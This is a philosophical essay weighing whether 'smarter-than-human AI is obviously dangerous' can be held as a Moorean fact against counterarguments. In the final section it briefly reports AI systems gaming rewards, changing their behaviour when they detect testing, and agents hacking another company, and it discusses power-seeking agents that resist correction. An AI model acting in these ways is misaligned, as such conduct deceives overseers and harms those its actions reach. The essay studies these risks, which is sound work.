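# Is smarter-than-human AI obviously dangerous? The weak and the strong reading of the claim

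## The claim and Moore's way of answering an argument

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence say some version of "Building something smarter than us is obviously dangerous," and some of them treat it as more certain than any argument against it. The "something" is superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The danger is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that determine what happens to them. Extinction is one form of it, but people could also survive with no further say in their own future. Much depends on such a system's goals. Researchers call a system aligned if its goals do not lead it to act against what its makers intend.

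People can agree that smarter-than-human AI is obviously dangerous while believing quite different things. Two invented speakers, Ruth and Omar, hear the claim at the same public lecture and agree with it. Ruth thinks nobody knows how to check what a superintelligence would be trying to do, and she puts the chance of disaster at about 15%, far more than anyone accepts from a bridge. Omar thinks disaster is almost certain unless researchers first work out how to align such a system, and he puts the chance at 98%. Both heard the lecturer correctly, but their difference could go unnoticed unless someone asked them for a number.

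Such a number is a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Ruth's credence in disaster is 0.15 and Omar's is 0.98, because they read the sentence differently. On the weak reading, it means that building agents (systems that act in pursuit of goals) that are more capable than humans and whose goals we are unsure of carries serious risk. On the strong reading, it means that if people build such agents before solving alignment, humans will almost certainly lose control. Omar accepts both claims, while Ruth accepts only the weak one.

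People easily confuse being sure of a risk with being sure of a disaster. Ruth may have a credence of 0.99 that the risk is serious but a credence of only 0.15 that the disaster will happen. She can sincerely say that AI is "obviously" dangerous, meaning that the chance of disaster is obviously too large to ignore.

Someone who says that smarter-than-human AI is "obviously" dangerous also hints that no counterargument, however clever, will change their mind. Philosophers have a respectable model for this attitude, though it can sound stubborn. The model goes back to G. E. Moore, who taught at Cambridge in the first half of the twentieth century.

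### Two hands and a dream

Moore gave the famous example in a lecture to the British Academy in November 1939, *Proof of an External World*. He said he could prove the existence of things outside the mind. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and added "and here is another". He concluded that external things exist, because two hands exist and hands are external things. Moore required that a proof's premises differ from its conclusion, that the person giving it know the premises to be true, and that the conclusion follow from them. He thought his own proof met all three conditions.

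Moore did not claim he could prove the premises. He admitted that to do so he would have to prove he was not dreaming, and he did not see how he could. He denied that this mattered: "I can know things, which I cannot prove."

A sceptic about the external world uses that admission. *Lunacy and Scepticism* (Sunday Grève, 2022) sets out the standard sceptical argument and the reply now named after Moore. The table gives both, with their general forms in the last row.

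| | The sceptic | The Moorean reply |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If I know that here is a hand, I know that I am not dreaming. | If I know that here is a hand, I know that I am not dreaming. |
| Second premise | I do not know that I am not dreaming. | I know that here is a hand. |
| Conclusion | So I do not know that here is a hand. | So I know that I am not dreaming. |
| General form | P1, P2, … Pn; so C. | Not C; so not all of P1, P2, … Pn. |

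The arguments in both columns are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Both sides accept the first premise. Logic therefore shows only that nobody can consistently accept both of the sceptic's premises and also claim to know about the hand, not which of the three to give up.

A Moorean decides whether to accept an argument by comparing how certain the competing claims are. Moore made this comparison in a later paper, *Four Forms of Scepticism*, which Sunday Grève quotes. Bertrand Russell had argued that Moore could not know for certain that the thing in his hand was a pencil. Moore counted the assumptions behind Russell's view and replied that it was not rational to be as certain of any one of them as of the proposition that he knew it was a pencil, so one of the assumptions had to be rejected. In a Moorean shift, one rejects a premise of a valid argument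 because the conclusion is less credible than the premise's denial.

Some historians think that readers have mistaken Moore's argument against idealism for an answer to scepticism. In *Moore's Fourth Condition* (2026), Doulas argues that Moore raised his hands in 1939 to refute a kind of idealism, the view that there are no material things, and not to answer the sceptic. Moore said so in 1942, when he distinguished "There are no material things", which a raised hand can refute, from "Nobody knows for certain that there are any material things", which he did not think he could refute so simply. Sunday Grève goes further and holds that the reversal in the right-hand column was not Moore's considered answer to scepticism either. Moore hoped to show that the sceptic's doubt made no sense, but he never finished the argument. Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique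 peut-il gagner ?* (the French version of a paper from 2005), disagrees and counts Moore as a genuine Moorean. The dispute matters little for the AI debate, because what people borrow from Moore is the comparison of certainties.

### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis did much to popularize the phrase "Moorean fact". In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) defines it as something each of us knows "better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary". His example is that we know a lot, including what penguins eat, who won a football final, and that here is a hand.

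Lewis's own example is the view that knowledge must be infallible, which he finds very plausible. On this view, a person who cannot rule out every possibility of error does not really know. But people can almost never rule out every such possibility, so they would know next to nothing. Lewis spends most of his paper trying to avoid choosing between infallibility and the claim that people know many things. If he had to choose, he would give up infallibility and keep the knowledge, because he considers both options mad but finds that one less intrusive.

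Often nobody can say which premise is false. Kelly cites the Australian philosopher David Armstrong on Zeno, the ancient Greek who argued that nothing moves. Armstrong concedes that philosophers may still not fully understand Zeno's arguments after 2,500 years, but he says nobody should conclude from them that nothing moves.

A small change of wording can stop a belief from being a Moorean fact. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rates "here is a hand" about as certain as any truth outside logic, but not "I know that here is a hand". His list of Moorean facts would include all kinds of facts about objects and other people, but probably not claims about knowledge, such as Lewis's own example. The two sentences about the hand are so close that people use them interchangeably in ordinary talk. Ruth's and Omar's readings of "obviously dangerous" differ considerably more.

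### Objections to Moore

The standard objection to Moore's proof from his hands is that it is circular. Crispin Wright, in *Facts and certainty*, illustrates the problem with an election. Seeing Jones write an X on paper is evidence that he has just voted, and if he has voted, an election is taking place. But the X is evidence of a vote only if the observer already has reason to think there is an election. In a country that held election drills as often as fire drills, the X would not show that Jones had voted. Wright's sceptic argues that, in the same way, the look and feel of a hand support "here is a hand" only if it is already reasonable to believe in a material world, so Moore cannot use the hand to establish that such a world exists.

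Moore had seen the difficulty. Doulas found lecture notes from 1938–39 in which Moore says that an argument begs the question, in the sense that matters, when a person's knowledge of a premise depends on knowing the conclusion. Moore could not turn this into a test for telling good proofs from bad ones, and he left the idea out of the published lecture.

Circularity is a serious fault in a proof, but it is less of a problem for someone who is only resisting an argument. Kelly describes this as playing defence. The sceptic has to supply a convincing argument, and the Moorean points out that its premises are weaker than the belief they are supposed to overturn.

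Wright has another objection, and this one does apply to the defender. Nobody would have accepted the sceptic's conclusion anyway, so a reminder that it conflicts with our deepest convictions doesn't help us find the sceptic's mistake, if there is one. Kelly replies that when a reader can't find a flaw in an argument, either it has none or the reader isn't sharp or informed enough to see it. A Moorean judges the second more likely. If this is dogmatism, Kelly says, it is an unusually modest kind, because it rests on a low opinion of one's own ability to find flaws. Kelly's defence seems right for Zeno's arguments. But the Moorean's judgment is reasonable only when the belief under attack really is firmer than the argument, and a stubborn person will feel that it is whether or not that's true.

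### The same move about superintelligence

Suppose Ruth now reads an essay that argues in eight steps that superintelligence carries no serious risk. One step is that systems trained on human writing absorb human aims. Another is that any fault in a system's goals will show up early, while the system is still weak enough to repair. Ruth reads the essay twice and finds no flaw, but she rejects it anyway. When a friend asks why, she says she is surer of the danger than she is of all those steps.

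Credences show what this commits her to. Call her doubt about a step 1 minus her credence in it. If the steps together entail the conclusion, probability theory requires that

credence in not-C ≤ doubt about P1 + doubt about P2 + … + doubt about Pn.

Suppose Ruth finds each of the eight steps 95% likely. Her doubts add up to 0.40, so her credence that the conclusion is false can be at most 0.40. But this is inconsistent with the credence of 0.99 that she already had that the risk is serious. If she keeps the 0.99, her doubts must add up to at least 0.99, and her average credence in a step must fall from 0.95 to just under 0.88. She can make this small concession on each step without saying where the essay goes wrong. The sceptic about hands has only two premises, so a Moorean who is 0.99 sure of knowing about the hand must lower their credence in at least one of them to about one half or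 lower. Long arguments are much easier to reject in this way, including long arguments for the danger. Somebody who is certain that life will go on much as before can reject Omar's reasoning just as Ruth rejected the essay.

Lewis's definition also includes the word "philosophical". On the version that Kelly examines, no philosophical argument can undermine a Moorean fact, but an experience or a scientific discovery still might. The claim that faults in a system's goals show up early is empirical, and engineers could look for evidence on it. If Ruth kept dismissing the essay after good evidence had come in, she would be claiming more protection for her belief than a Moorean fact has. Whether beliefs about AI can meet the conditions for such protection at all needs separate argument.

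Which arguments Ruth can reject in Moore's way depends on which reading she holds fixed. A second essay might reach a milder conclusion, that humans have a 70% chance of staying in control even if they build superintelligence before they solve alignment. Ruth can't reject this essay on Moorean grounds, because a 30% chance of losing control is a serious risk by anyone's standard, so the conclusion is compatible with the weak reading. She has to judge the essay's steps, and they may persuade her to double her 15% estimate. The essay does contradict Omar's strong reading, but he can dismiss it unexamined only if he is more certain that loss of control would follow than he is of the essay's premises. Agreement that superintelligence is dangerous, however widespread or confident, does not give him that certainty.

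So it matters which of the two claims, if either, can be used in arguments about AI the way Moore used "I have hands" against the sceptic. It also matters whether people who say "obviously dangerous" switch between the two, getting others to agree with what Ruth believes and then drawing conclusions that require what Omar believes.

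## What a belief needs before it can be held fixed against argument

Ruth rejected an eight-step essay without finding a flaw in it. She may have shown good sense, or she may have refused to think. In his 2005 paper on Moorean facts, Kelly tries to explain the difference. He sides with Moore and suspects that the sceptic's argument is bound to fail from the start. But he concedes that this position is hard to distinguish from dogmatism, and he spends much of the paper arguing that some defences of Moore fail.

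Kelly asks what someone claims in calling a belief a Moorean fact. They might mean only that no argument published so far gives good reason to drop it, in which case a new paper could force them to withdraw the claim. Mooreans usually mean more than that. When Armstrong denies that Zeno should persuade us that nothing moves, he adds that nobody else should either, including future writers. On Kelly's account, the Moorean predicts that nobody will ever produce a convincing argument against the belief, and also adopts a policy of treating every argument against it as a bad one.

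Such a policy could protect people from temptation. Someone who knows that clever arguments persuade them too easily can decide beforehand not to be moved, much as people decide before a sale how much they will spend. But then the policy is only as good as the prediction behind it. Kelly thinks Mooreans mean something stronger, that the correct rules for revising beliefs never allow a philosophical argument to overturn a Moorean fact, and that the prediction follows from these rules. He compares Mooreans to philosophers who held that arithmetic is true by convention. Those philosophers said that no observation would ever refute arithmetic because they thought anyone who understood it could see that experiments have no bearing on it, not because they were guessing about future experiments.

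Kelly prefers to place all beliefs on one scale, according to how well we know them, rather than exempt Moorean facts from the rules for other beliefs. He considers the rule that nobody should give up a belief because of an argument if they know the belief better than at least one of the premises. A Moorean fact is then an ordinary belief that we know so well that no philosophical argument can justify giving it up.

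### Being sure and having good reason

To use such a scale, a person has to place a belief on it. The obvious measure is how sure they feel, but McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that a rule of siding with whatever one feels surest of would permit wishful thinking and denial. He imagines a believer in astrology who is so confident that no new information would change his mind, and who would have to give up a whole body of beliefs if astrology were false. A Moorean defence of astrology should still fail. Peter Unger made a similar complaint about Moore, that nobody ever has the right to hold a belief no matter what. William Lycan lists this complaint among the standard charges.

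Kelly argued in 2005 that we should compare how reasonable the beliefs are instead of how confident people feel. For him, a Moorean reply is good if and only if keeping the common-sense belief is more reasonable than accepting all the sceptic's premises together. Rejecting a seemingly flawless argument is dogmatic when the believer has a strong feeling but the belief is not more reasonable than the premises. Kelly calls this norm "close to trivial". McPherson doesn't dispute it, but he complains that it gives little help in hard cases, where people disagree about which side is more reasonable.

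Confidence still gives a belief some support, because people tend to feel surer when their evidence is better. McPherson treats it as indirect evidence, and he gives an example of how such evidence can settle a dispute. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different results. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her figure without looking for the other's mistake. Her friend has good reason to believe that his calculation contains an error he can't locate. A Moorean believes the same about the sceptic's argument.

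### What consistency requires

Probability theory makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that premises P1 to Pn jointly rule out a belief M. If M is true, at least one of the premises must be false. A claim can't be more probable than something it entails, so

credence in M ≤ credence that at least one of P1, … Pn is false.

The probability that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. The sum can be larger because it double-counts cases in which two premises are both false. So for Ruth's eight steps, the doubts about the premises had to add up to at least the credence in M.

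If someone has a credence of 0.95 in M and faces an argument against M with five premises, their doubts about the premises must add up to at least 0.95. Their average doubt is then at least 0.95 ÷ 5 = 0.19, and their average credence in a premise is at most 0.81. They need not spread the doubt evenly. A person who has spotted one bad premise can put nearly all the doubt there and keep a high credence in the other four.

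Their doubt must average at least 0.19 per premise, and that is enough only if the premises almost never fail together. Someone who regards the premises as independent has to doubt them much more, because their credence that all five are true is then the product of the five credences, which can't exceed 0.05. If they trust each premise equally, their credence in each can be at most about 0.55. The table shows both figures for arguments of different lengths.

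| Number of premises against M, held at 0.95 | Least average doubt | Doubt about each premise if they are independent and equally credible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.0475 | 0.14 |

Ruth's small concession on each step of the essay was the minimum of this kind. If she had thought the eight steps were independent, she would have had to lower her credence in each to about 0.56, which is much harder to square with finding them plausible.

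The constraint also shows that a Moorean need not be more certain of M than of each premise against it. Moore said he was surer of his pencil than of any single one of Russell's assumptions, which is more than he needed. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.90 in M and 0.92 in each of five premises against it. Every premise is more certain than M, yet the doubts about the premises add up to only 0.40, so the person has to change something, and it could reasonably be the premises. Kelly (2008) makes the same point without numbers in *Common Sense as Evidence*. Even when an argument is plainly valid and we accept each of its premises, the rational response may be to stop believing all of them at once when we see what they imply.

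But the inequality gives no reason to keep M rather than the premises. Someone who starts with 0.95 in M and 0.90 in each of five premises is inconsistent, because their doubts about the premises add up to 0.50 and M can be no higher than that. They could become consistent by lowering M to 0.50, by keeping M and lowering each premise to 0.81, or by settling in between, with M at 0.70 and each premise at 0.86. McPherson's astrologer can do the same sums to protect his horoscopes. Only evidence can show which beliefs to give up.

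### Cases against principles

Sceptical arguments usually contain some general principle, such as the view that knowledge must be infallible. These principles can conflict with particular judgements, such as Kelly's "I know that my name is Thomas Kelly". In the 2005 paper, Kelly defends keeping the particular judgements and giving up the principles that conflict with them.

Kelly takes the terms of this debate from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Particularists start from cases in which they are sure they know something and use them to evaluate principles about knowledge, while methodists start from the principles and use them to judge the cases. Kelly regards these as two ends of a spectrum, with various forms of "reflective equilibrium" in between, in which people adjust cases and principles until they fit each other. One attractive reason to lean towards the cases is that people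 check a principle about knowledge by seeing whether it gives the right answer where they already know the answer. A principle that counts nearly all their best examples of knowledge as ignorance fails the check that could have given them some reason to trust it.

In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) denies that particularists and methodists hold different views. A methodist begins with a method for deciding what people know. If she claims to know that the method is correct, she starts from a claim to knowledge, as the particularist does; otherwise, her choice of method is arbitrary. Pickavance adds that people can turn claims into methods and back. A Moorean who begins with "I know I have hands" could begin instead with the method "reject any argument that I do not know I have hands" and still be a particularist. He also doubts that the two views can be separated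 by whether their starting claims concern one case or many. He concludes that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails, and that it would face serious problems even if Kelly's spectrum were real.

Kelly could give up the idea of two rival methods, along with Chisholm's labels for them, and still have a reason to suspect the general premise first. "All ravens are black" can't be more probable than "This raven is black" or any other instance of it, because a single white raven would refute it. This is a modest reason, though, because it doesn't show that particular judgements are reliable. A particular judgement such as "This raven is ill" may be a wild guess.

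### How special relativity beat common sense

Most Mooreans accept that science can correct common sense but deny that philosophy can. Lycan once wrote that metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that it is inconsistent to accept that science can correct common sense while denying that philosophy can, because scientific arguments against common sense depend on philosophical premises.

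Her main example is simultaneity. Most people assume that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game took place at the same time, they did so absolutely, and not just from somebody's point of view. According to special relativity, whether two events are simultaneous depends on the reference frame (roughly, the observer's state of motion), and no frame is more correct than another. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, keeps the common-sense assumption by holding that one frame gives the true answer. The two theories agree about every possible observation, so no experiment could decide between them. Physicists choose relativity because it is simpler and doesn't add a privileged frame that makes no observable difference. So they have given up a common-sense belief on the basis of a philosophical principle, that we should prefer simpler theories.

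Rinard infers from this that an argument made up entirely of philosophical premises could also overturn a belief, provided each premise was as strong as the preference for simplicity. She thinks the pattern is common. The beliefs that tables are solid and that the sun goes round the earth conflicted with theories, not with the data alone, and people needed some principle for choosing each theory over a rival that fitted the same data.

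Kelly's 2008 paper explains why science has an advantage here. A person may think a scientific theory is almost certainly false and still agree that some unlikely observation would make it very probable. If that observation is then made, they have to change their mind to stay consistent with their earlier beliefs. Kelly points out that a philosophical theory on which there are no chairs can't gain support this way, because it doesn't predict that we will run short of places to sit. This seems right about science in general, but it doesn't answer the simultaneity example, because the two rival theories there make the same predictions and any successful prediction supports both.

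Rinard herself mentions a better reply: perhaps absolute simultaneity was never as secure as "I know I have hands". It is a sweeping claim about every pair of events in the universe, and few people had examined it before Einstein. A principle strong enough to defeat it might be too weak to defeat a belief about one's own hands. Her step from one premise to a whole argument also needs care, because several premises can each be more credible than a belief but less credible than it when combined. This problem is smallest for short arguments like the sceptic's. One of the sceptic's key premises is that the appearance of a hand is no evidence either way on whether one has a hand or is a brain in a vat receiving a false appearance of one. Rinard finds this at least as obvious as the preference for simple theories. Her argument shows that nobody can dismiss an argument merely because its premises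 are philosophical, though she does not claim that the sceptic wins.

### Beliefs about more than hands

McPherson accepts for the sake of argument that Moore's reply works for hands, and asks what gives it force there. He suggests five indicators: how confident we are in the belief, whether many people without philosophical training already accept the opposing view, how much else we would have to stop believing, how well each side fits the ways of finding things out that we trust most, and whether there is a credible "debunking" explanation, on which the belief would seem well supported whether or not it was. "I am very beautiful" would be a poor belief to hold fixed against a philosopher who says that nothing is beautiful, because North Americans tend to overrate their own attractive qualities, but "Some sunsets are beautiful" doesn't have this problem. "I have hands" does about as well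 as any belief could on the first four indicators, and McPherson calls the fifth a draw.

Other beliefs that once seemed just as obvious are harder to defend. McPherson imagines somebody who hears for the first time that a brick is mostly empty space, raps it with his knuckles, and declares the physicists wrong. His belief should give way, even though he is confident and everyone around him agrees. Accepting the theory would change only his beliefs about solidity, the theory comes from experimental methods that people have learned to trust over their impressions, and his mistake is easy to explain, since a thing without visible holes looks solid. But in the seventeenth century, the same man might have been right to appeal to the brick against a poorly supported metaphysical theory. Whether someone can hold a belief fixed therefore depends partly on the case against it, and McPherson warns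 that we can't pick out the Moorean facts just by looking at them.

McPherson's main target is ethics. Some philosophers defend an "error theory", on which nothing is right or wrong. A Moorean reply is that torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong, so the theory is false. McPherson is very confident of that premise, but he thinks moral certainty supports a Moorean argument much less than certainty that we have hands does. One reason is that plenty of people who have never studied philosophy think morality is an illusion. Another is that giving morality up would leave nearly all our other knowledge in place. Moral beliefs also have an unusual number of credible debunking explanations, such as the influence of disgust and the interest that powerful people have in what others consider wrong.

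A defender of the moral argument can reply that these explanations are only candidates, and McPherson doesn't claim that any of them is correct. The premises of error theory are also controversial, and its supporters may have their own motives for finding it attractive. McPherson allows that a moral Moorean may still defeat a weak argument, but he casts doubt on the idea that, outside ordinary perception, overwhelming confidence is enough to defeat a strong argument.

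### Five tests

These disagreements suggest five tests for a belief that someone wants to hold fixed:

1. It is more certain than the opposing premises taken together.
2. It does not itself rest on a contested argument.
3. It survives reflection.
4. Informed people do not widely deny it.
5. It concerns a particular matter and not a sweeping generalisation.

Hardly anyone disputes the requirement of greater certainty, as long as "certain" means well supported by evidence. But this certainty is hard to measure, and the remaining tests are mostly ways to check whether a person's certainty is of the right kind.

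A belief that rests only on a contested argument can be no more certain than that argument. Suppose Omar believes a conclusion only because he accepts four premises, and a critic attacks one of them. Omar can't answer that he is surer of the conclusion than of the critic's case, because his only reason for the conclusion depends on the premise under attack. For this test to be useful, "contested" must mean that people who know the subject have specific reasons to doubt the particular argument. Nearly all beliefs rest on some inference, and philosophers have contested inference itself, so counting doubts about all reasoning would disqualify everything, including the premises on the other side.

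Reflection tests beliefs like the one about the brick, because reflecting properly means hearing the best opposing arguments and asking where the conviction came from. John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium famous, required exposure to all the plausible alternatives before the result counted. But surviving reflection doesn't prove much. McPherson cites Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, who argued that ordinary reasoners might go on committing the gambler's fallacy (expecting red at roulette because black has come up several times) even after hearing every argument against it. Kelly, who no longer advocated reflective equilibrium by 2008, still says in its defense that any plausible method will mislead people whose starting beliefs are bad enough.

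More people will dispute the test about informed denial. In its favour, McPherson says that it is conceited to assume, without some special explanation, that other people's judgement is much worse than one's own. However, his indicator counts people who have not studied philosophy, because Moore was defending ordinary people against philosophers. If the informed people are philosophers, some of them deny that tables exist. Whole societies have also taken false beliefs for granted, and Kelly's examples concern the shape of the earth and the relative intelligence of races. It seems best to use the test mainly to rule beliefs out. Widespread denial among people who know a subject is a strong reason not to hold a belief about it fixed, while the absence of denial is only a weak reason to do so.

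The most disputed test is whether a belief concerns a particular matter rather than a general one. Pickavance rejects Kelly's use of this distinction, and McPherson's moral premise is itself general, though he invites readers who object to this to substitute a particular case. Armstrong's "things move" sounds general too, but one moving thing is enough to make it true. More caution is needed with claims that a single exception would refute, though even some of those are very secure. Failing this test is therefore better treated as a reason for caution than as grounds for ruling a belief out.

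### A sunrise and a bridge

Moore's best examples concern what is in front of him now, but the tests don't rule out beliefs about the future. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is a forecast about one event, and the people who know most about the earth's rotation are the surest of it. It does depend on inference from the past to the future, which David Hume argued we cannot justify. Kelly reports that Armstrong counts the rationality of such inference as Moorean knowledge too, so Hume's argument can't overturn it. Without going as far as Armstrong, one can reply that Hume's argument applies equally to all forecasts and gives no special reason to doubt this one. A forecast can therefore pass the tests, though an astronomer's alarming new observations would still overturn it, as new evidence can overturn a Moorean fact.

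Conditionals vary much more in how certain they are. "If this bridge collapses while I am on it, I will fall" is about as certain as the sunrise. "If anyone builds a bridge without testing it, it will collapse" covers every untested bridge, so a single one that stood would refute it. The certainty of a conditional depends on how strongly the evidence supports the second part, supposing the first is true, and not on the "if … then" form. People often have little such evidence when the first part has never happened.

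A statement of probability can also be held fixed against argument, provided it isn't too exact. Someone may be almost certain that a danger is more than negligible without knowing whether its probability is 5% or 20%. If the statement is about what the present evidence supports, a harmless outcome doesn't necessarily refute it. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend takes a serious risk even if no car is coming.

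A walker reaches a new footbridge over a deep gorge. She learns that nobody has put any weight on it yet, and she can find out nothing about its design or its builders. She might make two different claims, "This untested bridge is unsafe to cross" and "This untested bridge will collapse".

When the walker calls the bridge unsafe, she means that, given what she knows, the chance of collapse is too high to accept for a walk. She may be 95% sure of this while thinking that the bridge will probably hold. Suppose her companion argues in five steps that it is safe: the builders were competent, they used sound materials, and so on. To stay 95% sure, she must doubt his premises by at least 0.19 on average, and by more if she thinks they are independent. Doubts of that size are easy to defend, because he knows no more about the builders than she does. Her claim concerns one bridge and rests on little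 more than the depth of the gorge and how little either of them knows. If he produced the engineers' calculations, or a loaded cart crossed safely, she ought to reconsider. An engineer who had checked a standard design might rightly call the bridge safe before any test, so the walker's claim is secure because of her ignorance, and the lack of a test is only part of that ignorance.

The same ignorance counts against "This untested bridge will collapse". To be 95% sure of that, she would have to know of a fault, such as a cracked cable, and roughly how much weight the rest could bear. Otherwise she would need an argument, perhaps that most ways of joining planks and cables would not hold a person. Her companion could fairly object that builders don't join them at random, and her forecast would then rest on a contested argument. She could still announce a credence of 0.95 and assign a doubt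 of 0.19 to each of his five premises, as before, but her evidence justifies starting at 0.95 only for the claim that the bridge is unsafe.

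## The weak reading: more capable agents with uncertain goals are a serious risk

Ruth accepts the weak reading. Like the walker facing the untested bridge, she thinks going ahead is unsafe even if building superintelligence will probably turn out well. Most of the disagreement about the weak reading is over the words "serious risk", but people could also accept or reject it because of what they take "capable", "agents" and "goals" to mean.

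### More capable agents, with goals we are unsure of

"More capable" here means better across a range of cognitive abilities, not just at one task such as chess. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) counts something as more intelligent than humans if it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A system could be ahead on some of these and behind on others, but Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the comparison meaningless, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. He also argues that human abilities are far from the limit of what is possible. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips can run at about two billion cycles a second.

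It is harder to say which humans to compare the system with. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. A system that outperforms any single engineer may not be more capable than a country full of engineers. But AI systems could also form groups and use technology, and copying a program is much easier than training an engineer. The weak reading is most plausible if "more capable than humans" means more capable than the people and institutions that would have to stop the system.

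The word "agents" narrows the claim. An agent, for Carlsmith, pursues objectives using a model of the world, as people do when they plan a trip to New York. He contrasts agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to resist. An agent whose objectives conflicted with ours might work to defeat the clean-up. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes a case for concern that doesn't mention agents, based on the power humans will gain by developing AI and on earlier sudden increases in human power. So someone who doubts that AI systems will ever be agents can think the weak reading applies to no real system and still consider AI dangerous.

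"Goals we are unsure of" could be good or bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains where the uncertainty comes from. Developers train AI systems with rewards that are only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Even when a system behaves well, many different goals could have produced the same behaviour, and it may behave differently after its release. Some current systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. As evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the paper cites August 2026 reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Those agents were not superintelligent, so the incident is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would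 behave, but it shows that developers can't yet infer a system's goals from its training.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe the general worry that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. "Some" could mean one goal in three or one in a million. A system that hates no one could still harm people as a side effect, for example by using up resources they need. The goals could also turn out to be good. Some writers have suggested that a superintelligence would discover the right moral values and act on them. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would agree about morality, and that a system could know what is right without choosing to do it. These objections are a reason not to count on the good outcome, but they don't rule it out.

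### Carlsmith on playing with fire

Carlsmith's version of the weak reading is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", and that we should approach it with extreme caution. He would say the same if the agents were biological. He urges this caution even though he thinks a catastrophe will probably not happen. He used a six-premise argument to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, which he put at about 5% in 2021 and over 10% a year later.

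People often support this kind of caution by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, and the reason seems to be greater intelligence, since humans are not stronger. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful. By the same reasoning, we should be careful about building agents more intelligent than ourselves.

Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. A single human with no education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and accumulated technology matter a great deal.

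Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI systems. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and they can test a system before they release it. The comparison would be less alarming if chimpanzees had bred humans for many generations and let only those who shared their fruit reproduce. But the chimpanzees might have struggled to tell which humans liked sharing and which shared only because a chimpanzee was watching. Carlsmith adds that it is a further question whether our control will be good enough.

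He thinks some of the worry remains without the comparison to chimpanzees. Humans have used their intelligence to build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and the arrival of such abilities looks like a very big event in the earth's history. If we release much more intelligence in non-human form, it is reasonable to expect dramatic effects and to wonder how well we could control them. This is a good reason to be careful, but it leaves open whether the chance of losing control is 1% or 50%.

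### Chappell's ultra-minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to show that the danger deserves attention even if we assume very little about it. He addresses fellow philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk, and he asks them which of these premises they reject:

1. Superintelligence is just a matter of time. Nothing in principle prevents it, and we should not assume that society or politics will. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
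2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, it is highly credible that humans would gradually lose power.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. If there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology that we can't be confident of surviving, that counts as such a risk.

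He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligence arrives within a decade, not the chance of disaster. If there is a 10% chance that its arrival ends in disaster, the overall chance of disaster within the decade is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Chappell thinks this is already too high to ignore when the disaster is the end of humanity.

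One reader objected that superintelligence is far less likely to arrive soon than Chappell allows. The reader argued that it has a tiny chance of arriving in any given decade out of all possible decades, and that current language models lack abilities a general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning it. The reader also recalled that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The field must have seemed to be moving fast at the time, but the first general-purpose digital computer took another hundred years.

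Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He also distinguished saying that something will happen from saying that it has a credible chance of happening. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle and still have regarded their time as unusually promising. He suggested imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thought it would be incredible to deny the present a place on it. If superintelligence came out of one of those periods and each was equally likely, ours would have a 1% chance. They may not be equally likely, but the sceptic would need a reason to put ours well below the average.

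Chappell's argument seems stronger here. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that estimates have since shortened, and that many people now expect this within a decade. Surveyed experts can be wrong, but someone who puts the chance far below 1% has to be extremely sure that they are.

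The objection is about when superintelligence will arrive, which doesn't affect the weak reading's claim about what happens if somebody builds it. A person who expects nobody to bridge the gorge for two hundred years can still think an untested bridge would be unsafe to cross. The weak reading therefore depends on Chappell's claim that we can't be confident of surviving superintelligence, which the reader's main objections did not dispute.

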